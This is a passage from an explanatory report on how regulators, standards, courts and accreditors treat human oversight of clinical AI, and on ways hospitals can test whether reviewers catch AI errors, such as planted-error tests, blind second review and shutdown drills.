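The August 2026 date for hospitals in Dennstädt and colleagues' June 2026 article is therefore outdated. Hospitals may need the extra time. The article cites an EU study in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

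Medical devices already have their own EU regulations, so there was a long argument over whether the Act's high-risk rules should also cover them. The political agreement of May 2026 kept them under those rules, and the law firm Taylor Wessing considers the matter settled. But the amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, where it can limit certain requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The articles it can limit include those on logging and on designing for oversight, but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to assign capable overseers should remain.

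A separate proposal would go much further. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to the part of Annex I where the AI Act applies only to a limited extent. Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not apply directly to products in that part.

Older tools may also be exempt. The high-risk rules cover a system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change, but a private clinic that buys a scan reader in 2027 might never have to meet these duties for it if the design never changes significantly.

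Software that drafts replies to patients may not be high-risk. It is probably not a medical device if its maker gives it no medical purpose, and it probably falls outside Annex III if it does not sort emergency patients. A physician in Europe could therefore send a dangerous AI draft without reading it, and no one would have breached Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help with classification, but they are not binding, and the Commission has not yet issued guidelines on what providers and deployers must do.

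The amendment also softened a duty that covers AI systems of every risk level. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, but now requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A hospital can prove that it took measures with a list of training sessions, but would have needed some kind of test to prove that staff understood the tool.

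### What the draft standards say about testing oversight

European standards are supposed to turn these broad duties into something engineers and auditors can check. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose) is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standards are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.

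Part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's national standards body, is a draft on human oversight. It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and "testing for automation bias". This distinction is promising because training can make physicians aware of the bias without making them less prone to it. Other clauses cover reaction times, overloaded overseers, retrospective review, and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

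The clause on testing is less than a page long, while the special rules for checking biometric identifications take up about three pages. Such a short clause probably doesn't specify how many errors a test should contain or how many misses are too many. It could also change, since DIN accepted public comments on the draft until October 7, 2026.

Part 1 of *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), the European standards organisations' companion draft on logging, follows the pattern of Article 12. It includes a clause on recording the people involved in a review only in its chapter on remote biometric identification. For other systems, it covers events that help a deployer monitor how the system operates. A supplier of medical AI could probably follow the standard without recording who reviewed an output.

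If the standards stay vague, assessors may fall back on checklists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, show what checklist items taken directly from Article 14 might look like. One is that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much, which a certificate would satisfy. Another is that a stop button exists, which a screenshot would satisfy. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best available option. They would like regulators to combine checklists with experiments on real overseers, but concede that experiments are expensive, may not carry over from one setting to another, and might need repeating after each update or change of staff.

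### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

What the human reviewer did already matters under data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An insurer's refusal to pay for treatment could well be such a decision. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 are meant to prevent this by requiring human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

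This standard covers both what reviewers are able to do and what they actually do. The organisation has to prove that it met the standard, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance. Under the guidelines, an organisation should also record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office similarly says in its guidance on AI that if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count in law as solely automated.

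Counting a lack of evidence against organisations is harder on them than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. It could also be unfair to a careful reviewer who has good reasons for agreeing with a very good tool nearly every time. That reviewer would need evidence besides the agreement rate, such as log entries for the records they consulted. An insurer whose doctors signed refusals at the speed alleged in the PxDx lawsuits would find such evidence much harder to produce.

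In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, an insurer might not escape Article 22 by naming a physician as the final decision-maker if the physician nearly always follows a computer's estimate. However, the case concerned loans, and a court would have to look at how the insurer's staff actually used the estimate.

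Article 22 probably doesn't cover most AI-drafted replies. Telling the dizzy patient to wait for her next appointment could have serious consequences for her, but it is doubtful that a draft that reaches her only if her physician sends it counts as an automated decision.

### Electronic signatures and insurance denials in the United States

Suppliers sometimes advertise that their logs comply with 21 CFR Part 11, a US regulation on electronic records and signatures. It applies to records that Food and Drug Administration rules require, such as those of drug trials and device manufacturing, and does not generally govern a hospital's patient charts. Systems must keep secure, time-stamped audit trails of the actions that create, change or delete a record, and changes must not hide earlier entries. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the signature's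 meaning, such as review, approval or authorship.

These rules help to show that a record is authentic, but they add little evidence that anyone exercised judgement. They do not require the audit trail to record viewing, so a compliant system could lack the entry for opening the emergency department's note, which was the most useful one in the dizzy patient's case. Labelling a signature "review" also does not make it better evidence that a review took place.

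Some state rules for insurers focus on the reviewer's conduct. Since January 2025, California has barred AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must make that decision by considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 requires a medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

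A batch of 50 signatures in ten seconds could hardly satisfy either law. But neither law specifies what evidence shows that a physician considered the patient's history, so an insurer may still begin its defence with a signature and a denial letter. A regulator could test that defence by asking for review times and records of which files the physician opened. Federal law also generally prevents states from applying these laws to the many employer health plans in which the employer itself pays the claims.

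Federal rules on clinical algorithms deal with what hospitals know about a tool before they use it. A rule finalised in late 2023 requires developers of certified record systems to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool for decision support, including facts about its training data, outside validation and maintenance schedule. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* describes a proposal by the US Department of Health and Human Services to remove this requirement in a rule called HTI-5. The department cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The comment period had closed by August 2026, but HTI-5 was not yet final.

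The essay in The Regulatory Review, an opinion piece by a company founder, replies that the disclosures were mainly for purchasing officers and quality committees, who use them to compare products and audit the ones they have. Without them, each hospital would have to negotiate for the same information. The argument is sound for oversight of the decision to deploy, because a committee cannot examine evidence it does not have. But the disclosures would not show whether the committee read them, or whether physicians later checked the tool's output.

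### Safety cases in the NHS

In England, two NHS standards require organisations to manage the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. The safety case, hazard log and clinical safety officer that NHS England expects for AI scribes come from these standards. The officer must be a registered clinician.

As written, the standards come closer to requiring a result than the AI Act does. A hospital worried about errors in AI drafts will probably list "clinician reviews the output" as the control in its hazard log. Under the standards, it should check that this control is in place and effective. It could test effectiveness by measuring whether reviewers catch errors. But the standards cover health software in general and prescribe no method or pass mark for a human reviewer, so a hospital may cite a training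 programme and a policy instead.

The organisation has to produce the safety case itself, and its own safety officer approves it. No outside body routinely certifies the finished document, so it is no more independent than a department's audit of its own sign-offs. DCB0160 also requires the organisation to collect and review safety concerns after launch, which would produce some evidence of operating effectiveness if staff notice and report errors.

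### Audit trails and signatures in court

In most malpractice cases, the patient has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the clinician's care fell below an acceptable standard and that this caused harm. Unlike a regulator, the court considers human oversight only as part of deciding this. A patient has no claim if the physician sent a sound draft unread, because this caused no harm, but a physician who checks a draft attentively can still be liable for missing an error that any competent colleague would have spotted.

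Because the patient has the burden of proof, a hospital can benefit from uninformative records. Patients' lawyers therefore ask for the audit trail as well as the chart. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to disclose the audit trail for the period after an operation, reasoning that it was likely to contain information directly relevant to the patient's care. Other courts may limit requests that are too broad or burdensome, and a lawyer who obtains the trail may need an expert to interpret thousands of rows.

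The dizzy patient's lawyer would use the audit trail to test the physician's testimony. If the physician testified that they had read the note about her fall before replying, but the trail had no entry for opening it, the jury would have a reason to doubt the physician. The physician could answer that a colleague had mentioned the fall. The court would then weigh the missing entry, the testimony and any other evidence together, which an auditor with a dashboard usually doesn't do.

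A signature mainly proves who took responsibility for the text. With a signature on the reply, the physician can't easily deny having sent it, and the patient's lawyer can attribute every sentence to the physician, including those the AI wrote. Pleading "I signed it without reading it" is more likely to hurt the defence than help it. A signature that a hospital gives a regulator as proof of oversight may therefore also be used in court to show that the physician is to blame.

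Courts also have to decide whether a computer's records are reliable. Courts in England and Wales have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The party that disputes the record has to find the fault, often in a system the other side controls. The nurses at Bridgend managed this only after experts had examined the blood sugar database.

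### Accreditors and the medical profession

Accreditors could fill some of these gaps because they visit organisations and talk to staff. URAC, a US healthcare accreditor, opened an AI accreditation programme in 2025 with separate tracks for developers and users of AI. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), a participant's account, describes it as the first AI accreditation in healthcare. In URAC's general accreditation process, reviewers first examine documents at their desks, then question staff and check that practice matches the documents in a validation review.

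An interview can reveal that a written policy has not been put into practice, for example if a nurse does not know how to reject an AI output. But staff can describe a procedure correctly and still not follow it when they are busy, and an interview cannot establish how many errors they miss.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance has seven elements:

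- policies and governance structures
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

A hospital could document most of these with policies, minutes and certificates. Quality monitoring and event reporting come closest to measuring results, but they cover the tool and its effects more than the reviewer's performance. The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations announced that more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

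The Joint Commission's ordinary inspections include "tracers", in which surveyors follow a patient's path through the hospital, observe care and ask staff to explain what they are doing. A surveyor could use the same method for AI by choosing a recent AI-drafted reply, asking the physician to show how they checked it, and comparing the answer with the audit trail. Watching a live review would be less conclusive, because most physicians will open the chart when a surveyor is watching.

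The American Medical Association (AMA) treats oversight as a question of liability. Its updated policy holds that human oversight cannot make up for poor system design or a lack of evidence that a tool works, according to Yesil (2026) in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*. This usefully corrects the habit of listing "physician review" as the answer to every risk. But the AMA represents physicians, who gain if liability moves to hospitals and suppliers, and its policy does not bind courts.

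Yesil, whose company sells health AI services, infers that hospitals will need to prove which data the AI used and which clinician acted on it. The policy may not have that legal effect, but Yesil describes a practical problem that would matter under any of these regimes. Clinical AI tools often read patient records through a shared service account, so the log contains the account's name instead of the clinician's. If the dizzy patient's hospital worked this way, its audit trail might show that the emergency department's note was opened at 16:02:55, but not whether her physician or the software opened it.

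## Tests that show whether reviewers catch errors

Laws and accreditors seldom require hospitals to measure how many AI errors their reviewers catch, but hospitals can do so anyway. The most direct way is a planted-error test, in which someone places known errors among AI outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. Biro and colleagues ran one in a simulation, and a hospital could run one in daily work. Other methods can test what planted errors don't, such as whether anyone can switch off a failing system.

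### Planting errors in live work

Suppose the dizzy patient's hospital wanted to test how well its physicians review drafted replies. Clinicians would first write faulty drafts, ideally copying errors the software has made, such as telling a patient to wait although her chart mentions a recent fall. Each draft would need a fictitious patient with a matching chart. The clinicians would also decide in advance what counts as catching the error, because a physician can edit a draft and leave the error in. The software would occasionally add the drafts to physicians' inboxes, block replies to the fictitious patients, record what each physician did, and then reveal the test. Some planted drafts should be correct, because otherwise a physician who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

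This test comes closest to showing whether a reviewer would probably have noticed a serious error. It tests the reviewer's knowledge and available time together, under a normal workload. But if a physician misses the fall, the result does not show whether the physician lacked knowledge or time. The test also covers only the errors that someone thought to plant.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists by adding 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a US hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The images had fictitious names, birth dates and identifiers, and the researchers kept the results out of official reports. Radiologists were told that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a case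 as planted.

In a study by Evans and colleagues, readers in the clinic missed 15 of 50 cancers, or 30 percent. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed only 12 percent of the cancers. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer was in the clinic, where about 1 percent of cases showed it during the study, compared with half in the laboratory. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the result is a good reason to distrust a test held in a training room with many errors for reviewers to catch.

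Family physicians would be harder to test than these radiologists because they know many of their patients and might notice an unfamiliar name in the inbox. Fictitious patients would be less noticeable in a shared inbox.

### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches all 60 planted errors might still miss some real ones. If the reviewer's true miss rate is *p*, the probability of catching all 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That probability is 5 percent when *p* is about 4.9 percent, so the hospital can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 5 percent. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of planted errors, gives nearly the same limit. The limit rises quickly if the reviewer misses any planted errors.

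| Misses out of 60 | Observed miss rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 10% | 18.8% |

If the hospital plants one error per 200 outputs and a physician reviews 50 outputs a day, the physician will receive one planted error every four working days. Reaching 60 would take 240 working days, about a working year. The hospital could easily change the model in that time, as Emory did, and the result would apply to a product no longer in use. A team of twelve would review 600 outputs a day, including three planted errors, and reach 60 in 20 working days.

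The team's result doesn't apply to each member, because each has seen only about five planted errors. If eleven members caught everything and the twelfth missed an average of one serious error in five, the team would still have about a 33 percent chance of a perfect score. To meet a stricter target and show that the team misses no more than 1 percent of errors, the hospital would need 299 planted errors without a miss, which would take about 100 working days.

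A short test can distinguish poor reviewers from good ones. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed two-thirds of the errors on average. A reviewer who misses that many has only a 0.4 percent chance of catching five in a row, compared with 77 percent for a reviewer who catches 95 percent of errors. Five catches in a row therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 188 in favour of the better reviewer, while any number of compulsory signatures has a ratio of 1, because both reviewers have to sign. One physician could supply the evidence from five catches in 20 working days.

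These calculations assume that reviewers catch or miss each error independently and, more doubtfully, that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

### False weapons at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for years, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener spots it and gives feedback. Many countries require this software. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

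Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88 percent of the projected threats, but that may overstate how well they would detect real ones. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65 percent of images showing loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those showing a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, but warn that officers might start looking for the flaws instead of the weapons.

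A hospital would face the same problem if its planted drafts did not read like the AI's real drafts. Reusing the model's past errors would help, provided reviewers had not already seen them.

### Whether test scores predict real performance

Real bombs are too rare for airports to check whether officers who do well on tests also catch real threats. Breast screening provides better evidence, because a missed cancer is usually found later. All UK readers of screening mammograms must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that issues sets of 60 test cases twice a year, according to an abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023).

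In a comparison of 452 readers in England, those who detected more cancers in the tests also tended to detect more in practice, but the correlation was only 0.18 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Readers whom the scheme had flagged for unusually low scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in practice, compared with 7.9 for the others. The tests could therefore identify a group that performed worse on average, but a score was a poor guide to any one reader's performance in practice.

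How well a test predicts performance in practice seems to depend on its content. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* randomly assigned 83 US radiologists to one of four test sets. The correlation between the share of cancers they found in the test and in practice was 0.46 for sets with 15 hard-to-find cancers and close to 0 for sets with 30 cancers. This supports testing people who review AI output with a few hard-to-find errors, even though such a test takes longer to produce a clear result.

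Laboratory results can also be too pessimistic. The Dutch screening programme relied on a laboratory study that predicted 4.52 detected cancers per 1,000 women if radiologists recalled 2 percent of women for further tests. In 2011, with a recall rate of 2.14 percent, the programme found 6.3 per 1,000. Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, suggest that the laboratory setting may explain the gap, though the programme had also recently switched to digital images.

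They therefore designed a study of real screening. Twenty-one radiologists recorded how suspicious they found each mammogram by swiping on a tablet, which gave the researchers 42,215 ratings to compare with later diagnoses. In a pilot session, the tablet slowed reading by about 8 percent. The method needs no planted cases, but the researchers must wait two years to learn which cancers the radiologists missed. It would work less well for AI-drafted replies, because a patient may recover despite bad advice.

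### Whether hospitals test AI review this way

It is hard to find a published example of a hospital or supplier that routinely plants errors to test the people who review AI output. Soares (2026), in *Oversight is only as strong as the evidence behind it*, recommends measuring whether human review works, but calls this "a proposal, not a current regulatory requirement". The article comes from Narrativa, which sells AI workflow software, and gives no example of a customer taking such measurements. The proposal is modelled on a 2023 mammography experiment.

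In that experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
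|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The figures come from different mammograms, so some of the gap could exist because the misleading cases were harder to begin with.

In a study published in July 2026, the same ten readers interpreted 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers working alone found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI missed, but with the AI they found 39 percent. They correctly cleared more of the healthy cases that the AI had flagged, 39 percent with the AI compared with 21 percent alone. A hospital should therefore plant omissions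 as well as false statements in its tests, because reviewers may be good at dismissing one kind of error and poor at noticing the other.

Both were research experiments in which the AI was wrong far more often than a usable product would be. They show that the method can reveal a serious weakness, but their percentages do not apply to any particular hospital.

Two regulators already suggest testing of this kind. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in 2026. It recommends that institutions regularly plant anomalies, as long as these do not harm anyone or worsen operators' performance, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with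 deliberately misleading information as an option. Neither document makes such a test compulsory, and the EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions' own use.

### Blind second review

A hospital can find errors that nobody thought to plant by having a second clinician repeat a random sample of reviews, much as a financial auditor would. The second clinician would write an answer from the patient's message and chart, without seeing the AI draft or the first physician's reply. A third clinician would judge any important difference between the two answers.

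Keeping the second clinician blind takes some effort. In many NHS breast screening centres, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, so the two readings are not fully independent. The third clinician is needed because the first physician is not always the one at fault. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted hospital quality measures from records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between staff and the AI.

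Blind review tests the result of oversight under real conditions. If the hospital has kept the drafts, it can also calculate a catch rate. Suppose the clinicians examine 500 replies and find that 25 of the drafts contained a serious error, and that physicians sent 15 of those without correcting the error. The physicians caught 10 of the 25, or 40 percent.

The main weakness is that a sample can miss rare errors. If 1 percent of sent replies contain a serious error, a sample of 100 has about a 37 percent chance of containing none. Planting errors avoids this problem but cannot show how often errors occur naturally. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used both approaches. It introduced 127 errors into radiology reports to compare how well people and AI models detected them, and separately checked 800 consecutive real reports and found 117 errors. Omissions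 were the most common type.

### An independent note before the draft

For an independent note, the software hides the AI draft until the clinician has written a short version of their own. After a consultation, a physician might list the main symptoms, the plan and any warning signs, lock the list, and then open the AI scribe's note. An auditor can compare the list, the draft and the signed version.

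This comparison tests whether the reviewer knew enough to judge the output, and whether they kept a correct view after the AI contradicted it. It is particularly good at exposing omissions, which are easy to miss in a fluent draft. Such comparisons appear to be rare. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in real use and found that none made a structured comparison of AI-written and human-written notes.

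Writing the note may change the review that follows. Soares cites research in which people relied less on AI after first forming their own assessment, though this did not improve accuracy overall in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment. Listing the warning signs first probably also leaves physicians better prepared than usual, so the test may overstate how well they normally review. The test takes up time that the scribe was supposed to save, which is a good reason to use it only on a sample. EDPS suggests a related test in which operators periodically make decisions without the system.

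### Direct observation

An observer sits beside the physician, or watches a recording of the screen, and notes what the physician opens, how often someone interrupts them and what happens when they want to reject a draft. This is the best test of whether reviewers have enough time and can intervene in practice. The observer may find that the blank-reply button is hidden in a menu, or that physicians answer messages while a patient is talking to them.

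Watching reviewers reveals much less about their judgement than testing them does. In the July 2026 study, cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the AI's help and 0.47 times without it. An observer would hardly have noticed the difference, yet the share of these cancers that readers found was 32 percentage points lower with the AI's help. People may also work more carefully when someone is watching them.

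### Drills for stopping a system

A drill tests whether staff can stop a system that has begun to fail, which none of these other methods shows. The organisers introduce a fault into a test copy of the software, for instance by making it leave urgent advice out of every draft. They record how long it takes someone to notice, whom that person contacts, whether the contact has the authority to suspend the tool, and how long it takes to switch it off. They also check whether staff can find the messages already affected and carry on working without the tool.

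Delays matter because the software keeps producing drafts until someone suspends it. A team that handles 600 drafts in an eight-hour day will receive another 150 if it takes two hours to reach someone who can do that.

A drill tests whether staff have the authority and practical ability to intervene. EDPS wants operators to have formal authority to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal, and a drill can show whether a nurse who has this authority on paper would use it. Staff who know a drill is under way will be looking for a fault, so how long they take to notice it is less informative than how long they then take to stop the system. For software that acts before anyone reviews its output, the organisers should also include cases it ought to pass to a human and count how many it passes on.

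### Objections to testing in live care

The most serious objection to planted errors is that dangerous advice could reach a real patient if the software failed to block a planted reply. A hospital should never insert an error into a real patient's draft. Using fictitious patients greatly reduces the risk because nobody would receive the reply. A fictitious chart could still trigger a bill or distort the hospital's statistics unless someone removes it.

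Real patients also wait while physicians answer fictitious ones. At 81 seconds each, the time the dizzy patient's physician took, 60 planted errors would take 81 minutes of physicians' time, and adding 60 correct drafts would double that. This is little time for a team of twelve over 20 working days. If a hospital cannot make the blocking reliable, it should run the test in a separate copy of the system, even though the result will be less realistic.

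Another objection is that testing changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more real targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback afterwards. With two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the extra trials.

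If clinicians respond as these students did, a hospital that keeps planting errors might therefore make its reviewers better at catching errors as well as measure how well they do it. But if it plants only wrong medication names, reviewers may get better at spotting those and no better at noticing a fall in the chart. The score would then overstate how well they catch other errors, so the hospital needs to vary the errors it plants.

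Cost is a stronger objection to elaborate experiments than to simple tests with planted errors. Langer and colleagues point out that proper tests require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, which a small clinic is unlikely to have. Hospitals that use the same product could share test cases, as UK screening centres do when they contribute cases to PERFORMS. Each hospital would still have to run its own test, because workloads and staffing differ.

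Staff may feel that management is trying to trick them. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had given written consent, so they knew about the study but not which cases were planted. A hospital could similarly announce the programme but not the dates. It should also not judge individuals on a few cases. A physician who catches 90 percent of errors has a 41 percent chance of missing at least one of five planted errors, so disciplining everyone who missed one would punish many good reviewers. The EDPS sensibly says that failures should lead to a review of the whole system instead of "scapegoating".

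### The records that tests need

A test result is itself a record, and an outsider needs other records to trust it. These would include which errors the hospital planted and when, which version of the software was running, how each reviewer responded and what the hospital counted as catching an error. The ICO asks organisations that test AI decisions through human review to document the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance.

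The hospital should write this plan before the test, because otherwise it could repeat the test until it got a result it liked. Reviewers who miss 10 percent of errors have a 12 percent chance of catching all 20 errors in a set. If the hospital ran five such sets and reported only the best, it would have about a 48 percent chance of reporting a perfect score. An auditor therefore needs every result, including those from tests the hospital abandoned.

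The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested its airport security officers but could not fully evaluate how well they performed, because its test records were incomplete and some were unreliable. GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that some airports had not submitted their results for projected threats between 2009 and 2014, although the TSA required them to. The TSA did not systematically look for national trends in the results it had. It had also found that the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes, in which role players tried to get past security, were unreliable.
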